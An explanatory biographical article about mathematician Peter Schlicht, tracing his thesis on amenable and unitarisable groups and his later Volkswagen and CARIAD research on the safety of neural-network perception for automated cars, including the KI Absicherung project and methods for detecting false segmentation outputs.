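# Peter Schlicht: from mathematics to AI safety research at Volkswagen and CARIAD

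## From group theory to Volkswagen and CARIAD

Peter Schlicht is a German mathematician who has worked on making artificial intelligence in cars safe. He studied at Göttingen and Leipzig, joined Volkswagen's research department in 2016, and by 2022 was working at CARIAD, the Volkswagen Group's software company. His publications from those years are about the neural networks that interpret camera images for automated vehicles, especially the mistakes these networks make. Nearly all of this work has several authors, from Volkswagen and German universities, who share the views in it unless a text says otherwise.

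Schlicht's career is interesting partly because he moved from group theory, where a statement needs a proof that holds for every case, to AI, for which nobody has such proofs.

### Göttingen and Leipzig

Schlicht's earliest documented work is his diploma thesis of February 2009 at the University of Göttingen (the diploma was a German degree later replaced by the master's). The mathematician Andreas Thom lists it on *Theses*, a web page of his students' work, under the title "L2-Homologie und die Vermutung von Whitehead". L2-homology is a technique from topology that uses infinite-dimensional spaces to measure the holes in a shape. The conjecture is presumably the one J. H. C. Whitehead raised in 1941, about when part of a two-dimensional shape with no higher-dimensional holes also has none.

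A doctorate in mathematics at the University of Leipzig followed. Thom gives its year as 2013. The German National Library dates the dissertation, Schlicht's *Amenable groups and a geometric view on unitarisability* (2014), a year later, and the gap may simply be the one between finishing a thesis and publishing it. Thom's own list shifts from Göttingen to Leipzig around 2011, so Schlicht probably followed his supervisor there. In the library record Thom appears as a contributor together with Gilles Pisier, who wrote a survey of the thesis's central problem, *Are Unitarizable Groups Amenable?*

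### The question behind the thesis

In mathematics, a group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo. For example, the shifts of the number line by whole steps form a group. A shift by 2 followed by a shift by 3 is a shift by 5, and a shift by −5 undoes it. A group is *amenable* if it contains finite sets that hardly change when one applies a move to all their members. In the group of shifts, moving the numbers from 1 to $n$ up by one removes 1 and adds $n+1$. Only two elements differ, and the proportion $2/n$ becomes as small as one likes as $n$ grows. *Thompson's group F is not weakly amenable* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which a group is amenable if one can assign a probability to every subset in a way that no move alters. This makes it possible to average fairly over the group even when it is infinite.

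All finite groups are amenable, and so are all groups in which the order of the moves makes no difference, as *An Algebraic View of Amenable Groupoids* (2026) sets out. The standard example of a group that is not amenable is the free group on two generators. It consists of all sequences of two moves $a$ and $b$ and their inverses, with no rule except that a move cancels its own inverse. Linking any two elements that differ by one of these moves gives a tree in which every element has four neighbours. A tree has no loops, so $n$ elements have at most $n-1$ links among themselves. Those use up $2n-2$ of the $4n$ link ends, so at least $2n+2$ links lead out of the set. One of the four moves therefore carries more than half of the set outside it, however large the set is, whereas a shift barely changes a long interval of numbers.

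The other term in the thesis title, *unitarisable*, concerns how a group can act on a Hilbert space, a possibly infinite-dimensional space in which lengths and angles are defined. A representation assigns to each element $\gamma$ of the group an invertible linear transformation $\pi(\gamma)$ of the space, so that combining elements corresponds to combining transformations. It is unitary if every $\pi(\gamma)$ preserves lengths and angles. It is uniformly bounded, a weaker condition, if a single number limits how much any $\pi(\gamma)$ can stretch a vector. Some uniformly bounded representations become unitary after a change of coordinates, meaning that there is one invertible operator $S$ for which $S\pi(\gamma)S^{-1}$ is unitary for every $\gamma$. A group is unitarisable if this is true of all its uniformly bounded representations.

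Amenable groups have this property, a result that Mahlon Day, Jacques Dixmier, and Masahiro Nakamura and Zirô Takeda proved independently around 1950. The proof is short enough that Ozawa, in *Dixmier's Similarity Problem*, fits the main step into a single formula. Take finite sets $F_n$ that change less and less under the group's moves, and define a new inner product (the quantity that determines lengths and angles) by averaging the old one:

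$$\langle h,k\rangle_\pi=\lim_{n}\frac{1}{|F_n|}\sum_{g\in F_n}\langle \pi(g)h,\pi(g)k\rangle .$$

Applying another group element only reorders the terms of the sum, except for a share at the edge of $F_n$ that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The new inner product therefore stays the same, and every $\pi(g)$ is unitary with respect to it. The uniform bound keeps the new lengths within a fixed factor of the old ones.

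Dixmier asked about the converse. Is every unitarisable group amenable?

Many non-amenable groups fit the expected answer. The free group on two generators is not unitarisable, and Alpeev (2020) recalls that subgroups of unitarisable groups are unitarisable, so any group that contains a copy of this free group is not unitarisable either. Mathematicians once conjectured that every non-amenable group contains such a copy, which would have settled Dixmier's question. But around 1980 Alexander Ol'shanskii found non-amenable groups without one, and since then the difficulty has been with groups of that kind.

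Dixmier's question was still open in the late summer of 2026. *Non-unitarizable representations of compact and discrete quantum groups*, from August, describes it as open in general, and *Relative property (T) for uniformly bounded representations*, from September, calls it a long-standing open question. OpenAI has since solved a related problem by proving that Thompson's group $F$, a much-studied group of piecewise linear maps of an interval, is not amenable, and *Thompson's group F is not weakly amenable*, from October, builds on that theorem. The theorem does not settle Dixmier's question, because non-amenability alone does not determine whether a group is unitarisable.

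### What Schlicht proved

Schlicht turned this algebra into geometry. *Amenable groups and a geometric view on unitarisability* (Schlicht, 2015), a paper with the same title as his thesis, studies the cone of positive invertible operators on the Hilbert space. Each point of the cone corresponds to a possible inner product. A representation $\pi$ moves these points, with $\gamma$ sending $P$ to $\pi(\gamma)P\pi(\gamma)^*$. If all these moves fix some point $T$, its square root is a change of coordinates that makes the representation unitary, and conversely every such change of coordinates yields a fixed point. A representation is therefore unitarisable exactly when the moves have a common fixed point.

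The cone also has a notion of distance, the Thompson metric,

$$d(x,y)=\left\|\ln\left(x^{-1/2}\,y\,x^{-1/2}\right)\right\| ,$$

and the motions preserve it. Quantities from the algebra then acquire a geometric meaning. Write $|\pi|$ for the smallest bound on how far the representation stretches vectors. The points that the identity operator reaches under the motions form a set of diameter $2\ln|\pi|$. The distance from the identity to the nearest fixed point is the logarithm of $\|S\|\cdot\|S^{-1}\|$ for the least distorting $S$ available.

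With these tools Schlicht reproves a theorem that Pisier had obtained algebraically: for each unitarisable group there are constants $K$ and $\alpha$ such that every uniformly bounded representation has a suitable $S$ with

$$\|S\|\cdot\|S^{-1}\|\le K\,|\pi|^{\alpha}.$$

Schlicht argues by contradiction. If no such constants existed, there would be a sequence of representations that need far more distortion than their size would suggest. He moves each one part of the way towards its unitary form, until its size is at most 2, and shows that the $n$-th one still needs a distortion greater than $n$. He then joins them all into one representation, whose size is also at most 2. Since the group is unitarisable, a single bounded $S$ must work for the whole representation, but its distortion would have to be greater than every $n$, which is impossible.

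The second half of the paper goes beyond reproving a known result and constructs a centre point for any finite set in a wide class of curved spaces that includes the cone. For three points, the construction takes the midpoint of each pair, which gives a new triangle at most half as wide, and repeats this so that the triangles shrink to a point. For a larger set, it starts from the centres of the subsets that leave out one point and proceeds in the same way. An amenable group has finite sets that any given group element barely changes, and Schlicht applies the construction to these. The element moves their centres by amounts that tend to zero, which gives a fixed point in the limit under a compactness condition that the cone satisfies.

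From this he derives two results about building larger groups. If a group has a unitarisable subgroup of finite index (roughly, one that fills a fixed fraction of it), the whole group is unitarisable. The same holds if a group has a unitarisable normal subgroup and an amenable quotient (roughly, what remains of the group when one ignores that subgroup). In the second case he also shows that $K$ does not grow and $\alpha$ grows by at most 2. Schlicht writes that both facts "seem not too deep", though apparently nobody had published them.

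Neither result answers Dixmier's question, and neither can produce a counterexample from known material. An extension of an amenable group by an amenable group is again amenable, so applying the second theorem to amenable groups gives only amenable groups. Monod and Ozawa showed in *The Dixmier Problem, Lamplighters and Burnside Groups* that every non-amenable group is the quotient of a non-unitarisable group by an abelian normal subgroup. A counterexample to Dixmier's question, if one exists, would therefore have an extension of this kind that is not unitarisable. Schlicht's theorem guarantees that unitarisability is preserved in the opposite order, when the normal subgroup is unitarisable and the quotient is amenable.

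*Geometric aspects of similarity problems* (2015) followed up on the geometric approach within months. It applies the same cone of operators to related problems about algebras of operators, and gives unitarisability results in special cases where the cone has a better-behaved metric.

### Lausanne, then Volkswagen

After his doctorate, Schlicht spent two years on a research stay at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, and in 2016 he joined Volkswagen Group Research in Wolfsburg as an "artificial intelligence (AI) architect". That puts the EPFL stay at roughly 2014 to 2016, with the February 2015 paper on amenable groups in the middle of it. The career details come from the best source for this period, a short author note at the end of *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues,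 2021). Schlicht wrote this engineering article with colleagues from Volkswagen and the group of Tim Fingscheidt, a professor at the Technical University of Braunschweig.

The note describes his task at Volkswagen as research questions on AI for automatic driving. It lists his interests as methods for monitoring, explaining, "robotizing" and securing deep neural networks. "Robotizing" is almost certainly a slip for "robustifying", which means making the networks less sensitive to disturbances in their input. All these interests concern what can go wrong with a network or how to detect that it has. The list does not mention higher accuracy, where most research effort went at the time. Bär and colleagues complain that the field had concentrated on performance and largely neglected robustness and certification.

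The note does not cover how Schlicht came to leave pure mathematics. Nothing in his documented work connects averaging over groups with averaging over pixels, despite their apparent similarity.

### What the networks do

An automated car must first identify what is around it, a stage engineers call *perception*. Its sensors are typically cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A central computer combines their data into a description of the scene, which other software uses to plan the car's path. If the description shows empty road where a child is standing, nothing in it will make the car brake.

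The usual tool for camera images is a *deep neural network* (DNN), a layered statistical model. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's output and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples with known answers and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the error. Because the weights come from training rather than from a programmer, a DNN can pick up patterns that no engineer could write down as rules, but nobody can tell from the weights what it will do with a new image.

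Much of Schlicht's work at Volkswagen concerns DNNs for one task, *semantic segmentation*, which gives every pixel of an image a class such as road, person or car. Bär and colleagues set out the steps. For an image $x$, the network computes a probability $P(s\mid i,x)$ for each pixel $i$ and each class $s$. The final map then assigns to each pixel the class with the highest probability:

$$m_i(x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{s}\,P(s\mid i,x).$$

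A pixel with 60% for road and 40% for person becomes road, and the 40% disappears from the map.

The standard measure of quality is *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of the predicted region with the true one, divided by the area the two cover together. In terms of pixels,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that correctly received a class, $FP$ those that received it wrongly, and $FN$ those that should have received it and did not. Suppose a pedestrian covers 80 pixels, the network marks 100 pixels as a person, and 60 of them are right. Then $TP=60$, $FP=40$ and $FN=20$, and the IoU is $60/120$, or 50%. Averaging over all classes gives the mean IoU.

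For their own experiments, Bär and colleagues used ICNet, a 2018 network designed for speed. It processes each image at three sizes, taking the overall layout from the small version and fine edges from the larger ones. It reached a mean IoU of 67.26% on the validation images of Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street photographs with every pixel labeled. At a resolution of 1024 by 2048 pixels, it processed about 19 images a second on one graphics card and about 26 on another. Bär and colleagues found these results promising for use in cars, and the results are evidence that a network can segment street scenes at roughly the speed driving requires.

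These scores are much weaker evidence of safety. Mean IoU is an average over classes and over a whole set of images, so a network can score well by outlining roads and buildings accurately and still miss a person completely in one frame. A distant pedestrian takes up few pixels, so missing one barely changes the score. The scores also come from ordinary images, whereas the article is about images that someone has altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but that cause the same network to fail badly.

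### From Volkswagen to CARIAD

By January 2021, when the article appeared as a preprint, Schlicht's affiliation had changed from Group Research to Volkswagen Group Automation, also in Wolfsburg. His frequent co-author Fabian Hüger was there too. In these years Schlicht also co-wrote a safety strategy connected with KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on how to show that AI perception in cars is safe.

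Schlicht's next listed affiliation is CARIAD. The Volkswagen Group set up this company in 2020 as the Car.Software Organisation, to bring software development for its car brands into one company, and renamed it in 2021. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022), a preprint from June 2022, is about how serious the public considers different perception errors to be. It lists Schlicht under "CARIAD SE, Wolfsburg" and Hüger under Volkswagen AG, so the two no longer shared an affiliation by then. The senior mathematician on the study was Hanno Gottschalk, then at the University of Wuppertal and later at the Technical University of Berlin. MATH+'s *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI* includes an earlier paper with both Hüger and Schlicht among his publications.

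Schlicht therefore moved to CARIAD between the two preprints, in 2021 or the first half of 2022. His last documented affiliation, CARIAD SE in June 2022, is more than four years old and doesn't show where he works now.

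## The German AI assurance project and the 2020 safety strategy

From July 2019 to June 2022, Volkswagen led KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a research project in which car makers, suppliers and research institutes tried to agree on how to show that a neural network in a car is safe enough. Schlicht's most direct contribution to that question is *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020). HAD stands for highly automated driving. Schlicht wrote the paper with Timo Sämann of the car supplier Valeo and Fabian Hüger, his closest co-author at Volkswagen.

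### The project and Schlicht's part in it

In its final report, the engineering firm umlaut, a participant, quotes Volkswagen's statement of the project's aim. The partners were to develop methods for making AI functions in automated cars safe, build an argument that one such function is safe, and use the results to help the industry agree on how to test AI.

The project had a budget of €41 million, of which the German economics ministry paid €19.2 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The 24 partners were four car makers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers, seven technology companies and eight research institutions. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied AI research, was the deputy leader and coordinated the scientific work.

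The partners all worked on one example, pedestrian detection. Nagel (2022), in *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, Valeo's final report, lists the main tasks: building the detection functions, generating artificial street scenes to train and test them, developing methods to find and reduce their weaknesses, and combining the results into one safety argument. Nagel compares the methods with medical examinations. Some only watch the network from outside for abnormal behaviour, others look inside it, as doctors do with a contrast agent, and others intervene and change it. The project aimed at an agreement more than at a product, and its planned results fit that aim. Of the 147, 73 were requirements, definitions, evaluations, guidelines and the like, and only 18 were methods and measures.

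Schlicht's formal role in the project is unclear. The partner lists name companies rather than people, and there is no evidence that he led a work package. He co-wrote the strategy paper, which the project funded, and reviewed a second paper from the project, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), which thanks him in its acknowledgements for "thoughtful comments".

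He also helped run a workshop closely tied to the project. SAIAD, short for Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving, takes place at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. The 2020 organisers all belonged to KI Absicherung, according to SAIAD (2020), and that year's *Call for Papers* lists Schlicht on the programme committee. He later became an organiser, including in 2023, when CVPR announced the workshop under the broader name *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*. According to his biography on SAIAD's page of organisers, he joined CARIAD in 2020 as the lead of its AI competence centre, which is earlier than the affiliations on his papers suggest. If the date is right, he held this post for most of the project. The 2025 *call for papers* still lists him at Volkswagen Group Research, but this entry may be out of date.

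Volkswagen was also a partner in a sister project, KI Delta Learning, which Mercedes-Benz led from 2020 to 2022. Porsche's *AI Delta Learning* also lists CARIAD as a partner. The aim was to teach a network only what has changed, such as a new camera or another country's stop signs, without retraining it from scratch. There is no evidence that Schlicht took part.

### How Hüger presented the work

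Fabian Hüger is an electrical engineer with a doctorate from the University of Kassel and a master's degree from the University of California, Santa Barbara. He joined Volkswagen Group Research in 2010, six years before Schlicht. In September 2021 he presented KI Absicherung at EDCC, a European conference on dependable computing. His slides, *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, list his affiliation as "Volkswagen & CARIAD" and begin with an introduction to CARIAD (Hüger, 2021), but the June 2022 preprint he wrote with Schlicht and others lists him only at Volkswagen AG. He may have worked for both companies for a time.

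Hüger argued that test driving alone cannot make a car's safety plausible. Situations arise on the open road that nobody thought of, and every software update changes the system the drivers tested. A manufacturer therefore needs an argument for why the system works, and must keep checking that argument after the car is on sale.

This takes two groups of experts who had worked largely apart. Hüger drew them as two countries, "AI Land" and "Safety Land". The project paired each developer of a method with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy", who helped turn the method into evidence for the safety argument. By then the partners were developing and evaluating about 80 methods. Hüger named the 2020 strategy as one of three papers the partners drew on for the project's list of safety concerns.

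### From a weakness to a failure

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken circuit. But a DNN can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the computer works correctly. In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a preliminary document for such cases, ISO/PAS 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). Sämann and colleagues found it too general to be useful in practice. The document also covered machine learning only in cars where a human driver keeps watch and takes over when something goes wrong.

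Sämann and colleagues propose an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets its safety goals. The evidence can be statistical or come from a well-documented development process. Much of the argument must address the network's mistakes, so they first explain how these mistakes arise.

In their account, every DNN has *insufficiencies*, latent weaknesses that only show when particular data trigger them. The network then makes an *error*, a measurable malfunction such as a missed object, a false alarm, a wrong position or a late answer. An error may cause a *failure* of the whole driving system, such as braking for no reason. Many errors are harmless, depending on the traffic situation and the rest of the car. Engineers can therefore reduce the network's insufficiencies and also design the vehicle so that errors do not become failures.

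Sämann and colleagues sort the insufficiencies into five groups:

- *Generalisation.* The network does worse on data that differ from its training data. If it learned from European cities, it will be less accurate in Asian ones. The difference can also lie within the car's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions for which its makers designed it. New car models or unfamiliar clothing are enough.
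- *Robustness.* Disturbances in the input, such as dust or squashed insects on the lens, reduce performance. Attackers can also cause them on purpose, for example with stickers that look harmless to people.
- *Explainability.* Nobody can say exactly which features of an image led to a decision.
- *Plausibility.* The output can be physically impossible, such as a pedestrian of an absurd size. This group also includes false predictions that the network makes with high confidence.
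- *Efficiency.* The network needs computing time and memory, which are scarce in a car. A demanding network may leave no room for another one as a backup.

They claim that these groups cover all insufficiencies, but the boundaries between them are unclear. Rainy weather counts as a problem of generalisation and raindrops on the lens as a problem of robustness, although rain causes both. Poor explainability does not really fit the definition, because no image triggers it and it produces no wrong answer. It makes the other weaknesses harder to find.

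### Causes, mechanisms and metrics

Sämann and colleagues divide the causes into inherited and acquired ones, a distinction borrowed from the debate about nature and nurture. Inherited causes lie in the principles of current AI, which they doubted could produce anything like common sense. They expected little progress on this in the short term, so they accepted these causes as given. They made that judgement in early 2020, and general-purpose AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. It was still a reasonable assumption for engineers who had to build a car.

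Acquired causes come from choices developers make and can change. They include the specification of the ODD and the data, the network's structure, its training, and post-processing. For example, a data set in which some classes are rare can worsen an existing weakness.

A *safety mechanism* is any analysis or change that reduces an insufficiency. Sämann and colleagues arrange the mechanisms by stage of development:

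| Stage | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Several networks, or camera and lidar together | One can compensate for the mistakes of another |
| Data preparation | Altered copies of the training images | The network learns to cope with disturbances |
| Training | More weight on pedestrians in the car's path | The network learns to avoid the most dangerous misses |
| After training | Calibration | The network's confidence comes closer to how often it is right |
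| Testing | Heatmaps of the image areas behind a decision | Experts can spot a network that relies on the wrong features |
| Operation | Detection of images unlike the training data | The car can slow down when the network is out of its depth |
| Maintenance | Transfer learning | The network adapts to a new camera with less retraining |

Their list also includes training one network on the output of a better one, and giving some classes more weight than others.

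Calibration shows how limited a single mechanism can be. A common method is temperature scaling, which changes one number. A network gives each class $s$ a score $z_s$ and converts the scores into probabilities, and the method divides all scores by a constant $T$ first:

$$P(s)=\frac{e^{z_s/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Suppose the score is 4 for road and 0 for person. With $T=1$ the network is 98% confident that it sees road, and with $T=2$ it is 88% confident. If the pixel shows a person, the answer is still wrong, because raising $T$ does not change the order of the classes. The lower confidence only helps if another part of the car monitors it and reacts.

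Other entries in the list are closer to research goals than to tools. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a network behaves safely for a whole range of inputs, did not scale to the large networks in use at the time. Sämann and colleagues say they can recommend no mechanism for new kinds of objects that appear on the roads after the car goes on sale.

They propose four kinds of metric to test whether a mechanism works. Prediction quality metrics, such as IoU, compare the network's output with the truth. Efficiency metrics measure running time, the number of operations and memory. Data metrics assess the training and test sets, for instance how well they cover the ODD or how realistic artificial images are. Safety metrics use the network's inner workings, such as maps of its uncertainty, to make statistical statements about safety.

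### One missed pedestrian

For example, dirt on a car's camera lens can make the network label a pedestrian as road. The insufficiency is the network's lack of robustness, and a likely acquired cause is that the training images all came from clean cameras. The trigger is a patch of dirt that covers part of the pedestrian, and the error is the wrong label. The error has no effect if she is on the pavement, but it becomes a failure if she is in front of the car and the car does not brake because no other sensor detects her.

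The developers could add artificial dirt to the training images and measure the effect on a test set. The natural metric is recall, the share of pedestrians that the network finds. Say the network finds 95 out of 100 pedestrians in clean images but only 70 when dirt is added to the same images. After retraining, it finds 88. The developers would cite this improvement in the assurance case as evidence that the mechanism works.

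It would not be evidence that the car is safe, since the network still misses 12 out of 100 pedestrians. A lidar might find most of those. If it missed 5% of pedestrians independently of the camera, the two together would miss only 0.6%. But one splash of mud can cover both sensors, and then the calculation no longer holds. The strategy covers each of these considerations but gives no threshold for acceptable misses and no established way to check that artificial dirt resembles real dirt.

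### How well the strategy holds up

Sämann and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the paper a first draft and write that industry should not treat it as a comprehensive and valid strategy. They leave the link between particular mechanisms and particular insufficiencies to future work, which is a large gap because an engineer would want to look up that link. They also say that safety metrics are "hardly researched" and that they know of no solid way to measure how well a data set covers the ODD. In practice, this leaves the assurance case with metrics like IoU, which are weak evidence of safety.

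They also assume that reducing insufficiencies is the same as increasing safety, but their own categories show why it may not be. Running several networks side by side improves robustness but reduces efficiency, and the strategy has no rule for weighing one against the other. A mechanism can also remove many errors that would never have caused a failure, which would improve the numbers without making anyone safer.

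The project closed part of the gap between mechanisms and insufficiencies. Hüger showed the complete sequence the strategy intended, from requirement to test results, but only for one weakness, the brittleness of DNNs. The requirement was that the network should keep performing under reasonable disturbances, and the metric was its performance on corrupted images. One of the methods was AugMix, a published technique that trains a network on mixtures of altered images. The partners tested it on 14 kinds of corruption not used in training, and Hüger reported better robustness and generalisation.

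*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a later list by engineers at Bosch, starts instead from the paper that Schlicht had reviewed and extends its nine concerns to fourteen. Stephanie Abrecht and Shervin Raafatnia worked on both papers. The later paper's causal chain, taken from ISO 21448, is almost the same as the one in the 2020 strategy: a triggering condition activates an insufficiency, which leads to a wrong output and possibly to dangerous behaviour by the car.

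The main difference is that their list covers the sources of insufficiencies, many of which lie outside the network. They group the concerns by whether they come from the open world in which the car drives, the data, the network itself, or the way developers evaluate it. One concern is that nobody can fully specify an ODD, since the possible combinations of objects, light, colours and textures are practically endless. Sämann and colleagues mention specifying the ODD as an acquired cause, but treat it as a development step that can be done well or badly. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a gap always remains, however careful the developers are. They use electric scooters as an example of how the world changes. Many data sets did not contain them, so a network would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

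Abrecht and colleagues also deliberately leave out a general catalogue of remedies. The same wrong output can have different sources that need different remedies, and one remedy, such as combining sensors, can help with several concerns. How well a remedy works depends on the system. If they are right, the general table of mechanisms and insufficiencies that the 2020 strategy promised may not be possible, and each manufacturer has to work out the links for its own car. This view seems more realistic, but it makes an industry-wide agreement less useful, because the partners can agree on the form of the argument but not on its content.

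### Standards and the successor project

The standards have changed a good deal since 2020. ISO published SOTIF as a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. Abrecht and colleagues explain that manufacturers must now show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and monitor their cars in use to find new risks. Sämann and colleagues had listed the reporting of failures on the road as an open question.

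When Hüger gave his talk in 2021, ISO 26262 had no specific rules for machine learning, and a standard on AI safety in road vehicles was only a proposal. ISO published such a document, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the partners of KI Absicherung planned to bring their results to the committee that wrote it. It is not clear how much of their work the document includes, or whether any of it originated with Schlicht.

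A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, began in March 2025 and will run until February 2028. It has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million, half of it public money, according to *Trustworthy autonomy* from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). DLR and the software company DXC Luxoft coordinate the project. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* lists CARIAD and Porsche as partners, but not Volkswagen AG, which led the earlier project. There is no evidence that Schlicht takes part.

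The new project builds on the results of KI Absicherung and again uses pedestrian detection as its example, moving in three steps from static scenes to complex moving traffic. It also applies ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 together. Fraunhofer IKS says the project aims to lay the foundations for a generally accepted and practical safety certification of AI. The industry evidently still lacked such a certification in 2025, almost three years after KI Absicherung ended.

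## Work with Braunschweig and Wuppertal on detecting and resisting perception errors

The 2020 safety strategy listed many safety mechanisms but tested none of them. Schlicht worked on specific mechanisms with two university groups, mostly between 2018 and 2022. The Wuppertal group looked for ways to detect when a network has made a mistake, and the Braunschweig group tried to build networks that withstand disturbed or manipulated images.

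### The two university groups

dblp's *Peter Schlicht*, an entry in a database of computer science publications, lists 27 refereed papers up to June 2024. He wrote 13 of them, from 2019 to 2022, with Tim Fingscheidt, who works at Braunschweig's Institute for Communications Technology. Another seven, from 2019 to 2023, are with Matthias Rottmann, a mathematician at Wuppertal, and Hanno Gottschalk co-wrote six of those. The two sets do not overlap, so the two groups account for 20 of the 27 papers. Hüger is an author of all 20.

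Gottschalk, like Schlicht, came to the subject from theory. According to MATH+, he earned his doctorate in mathematics in 1999, qualified as a professor with work on quantum field theory, and spent four years at Siemens Energy before going to Wuppertal in 2011. He moved to Berlin in April 2023.

It is hard to tell what the Volkswagen authors contributed. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that Volkswagen paid for part of the work, and *GAN- vs. JPEG2000 Image Compression for Distributed Automotive Perception* (Löhdefink, Bär and colleagues, 2019) thanks the company for its support. Neither paper states who did what. Schlicht is not the first author of any of the 27 papers, and in this field the first author has usually done most of the work. The university researchers probably ran most of the experiments, while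 Volkswagen supplied research problems, money and advice.

### How to spot a false segment

A segmentation network divides an image into *segments*, connected groups of pixels with the same class. A segment is false if it overlaps no true region of its class, for example when the network marks a person where there is only a shadow. Rottmann and colleagues wanted to find such segments while the car is driving, when nobody can supply the correct labels.

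They go back to the class probabilities, which the final map throws away. Let $f_z(y)$ be the probability of class $y$ at pixel $z$, $\hat y_z$ the most probable class there, and $q$ the number of classes. Two numbers express how undecided the network is at that pixel, the entropy $E_z$ and the probability difference $D_z$:

$$E_z=-\frac{1}{\log q}\sum_y f_z(y)\log f_z(y),\qquad D_z=1-f_z(\hat y_z)+\max_{y\neq\hat y_z}f_z(y).$$

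The entropy and $D_z$ are both 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. The entropy takes every class into account, while $D_z$ uses only the two most likely.

The next step is to average these numbers over each predicted segment $k$:

$$\bar D(k)=\frac{1}{|k|}\sum_{z\in k}D_z ,$$

and likewise for the entropy. Networks are nearly always undecided at the edge of an object, so Rottmann and colleagues also compute separate averages for the boundary and the interior. They add the segment's size and the ratio of its size to its boundary, which is low for thin or ragged shapes. This gives 15 measures per segment, and they add the average probability of each class.

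A second, much simpler model then judges the segment. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each measure $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the segment is real:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots)}}.$$

The weights come from labeled images, for which the truth is available. A penalty on large weights pushes those of unhelpful measures to zero.

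Suppose a network chooses among three classes and labels two segments as pedestrians. In the first segment, every pixel has the probabilities 90% person, 5% road and 5% pavement, so $\bar D=1-0.9+0.05=0.15$ and the average entropy is 0.36. In the second segment, the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, so $\bar D=0.9$ and the average entropy is 0.86. The final map shows both pedestrians the same way. If the second model used only $\bar D$, with the invented weights $w_0=4$ and $w_1=-6$, it would give the first segment a 96% chance of being real and the second segment a 20% chance.

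Rottmann and colleagues also use a linear regression on the same measures to estimate how well each segment fits. The regression predicts an adjusted version of the segment's IoU with the true regions of its class that it touches. The adjustment leaves out any part of those regions that other predicted segments of the class already cover, because ordinary IoU can give a good prediction a low score. Suppose a tree covers 100 pixels, and a traffic light in front of it splits the prediction into correct pieces of 80 and 15 pixels, with 5 pixels lost. The small piece has an ordinary IoU of only 15/100, or 15%, but an adjusted IoU of 15/20, or 75%.

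### How well the second model works

The main test used the 500 Cityscapes validation images and two versions of DeepLabv3+, a published segmentation network. Rottmann and colleagues chose a strong version built for servers and a weak one built for mobile devices. They fitted the second model to a random half of the data, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results of ten such runs.

| | Strong network | Weak network |
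|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 79.72% | 61.85% |
| Predicted segments | 45,194 | 42,261 |
| False segments | 11,331 | 17,671 |
| Accuracy if every segment counts as real | 74.93% | 58.19% |
| Accuracy with entropy only | 76.32% | 68.57% |
| Accuracy with all measures | 81.91% | 78.93% |
| AUROC with entropy only | 77.94% | 76.74% |
| AUROC with all measures | 87.71% | 86.77% |
| $R^2$ of the overlap estimate, entropy only | 49.02% | 49.12% |
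| $R^2$ of the overlap estimate, all measures | 74.97% | 81.48% |

AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random real segment above a random false one, so random guessing gives 50%. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in overlap that the estimate accounts for.

A quarter of the strong network's segments were false, despite its mean IoU of almost 80%. The second model found 6,851 of them and missed 4,480, about nine per image. Its accuracy implies it also flagged roughly 3,700 real segments as false. A stricter threshold would find more false segments but also flag more real ones. With an AUROC of 88%, the model is useful as a warning signal, but a car could not simply delete every segment it flags.

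The comparison with entropy also overstates the benefit of combining measures. For a single measure, $R^2$ is the square of its correlation with the overlap. The correlation for $\bar D$ was about −0.85 with both networks, so $\bar D$ alone would have reached an $R^2$ of about 72%. The other measures add two or three percentage points with the strong network and about nine with the weak one, so with the strong network nearly all of the gain over entropy comes from choosing a better pixel measure.

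The method is not limited to street scenes. On brain scans with tumours it reached an AUROC of about 92%, although its accuracy of 89% was barely higher than the 88% from calling every segment real. Each test took its training and test data from the same collection, so the scores don't show how well the model would work in another city, with another camera or in different weather. They also count segments regardless of whether a mistake would have changed how the car drove.

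The method's most serious limitation is that it only judges segments the network has predicted. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no "person" segment to examine, and the road segment around her still overlaps real road. *MetaFusion* (2019), another joint paper with Schlicht, addresses such misses for rare classes. It uses a decision rule that reports these classes more readily, then applies the segment model to discard the additional segments that look false.

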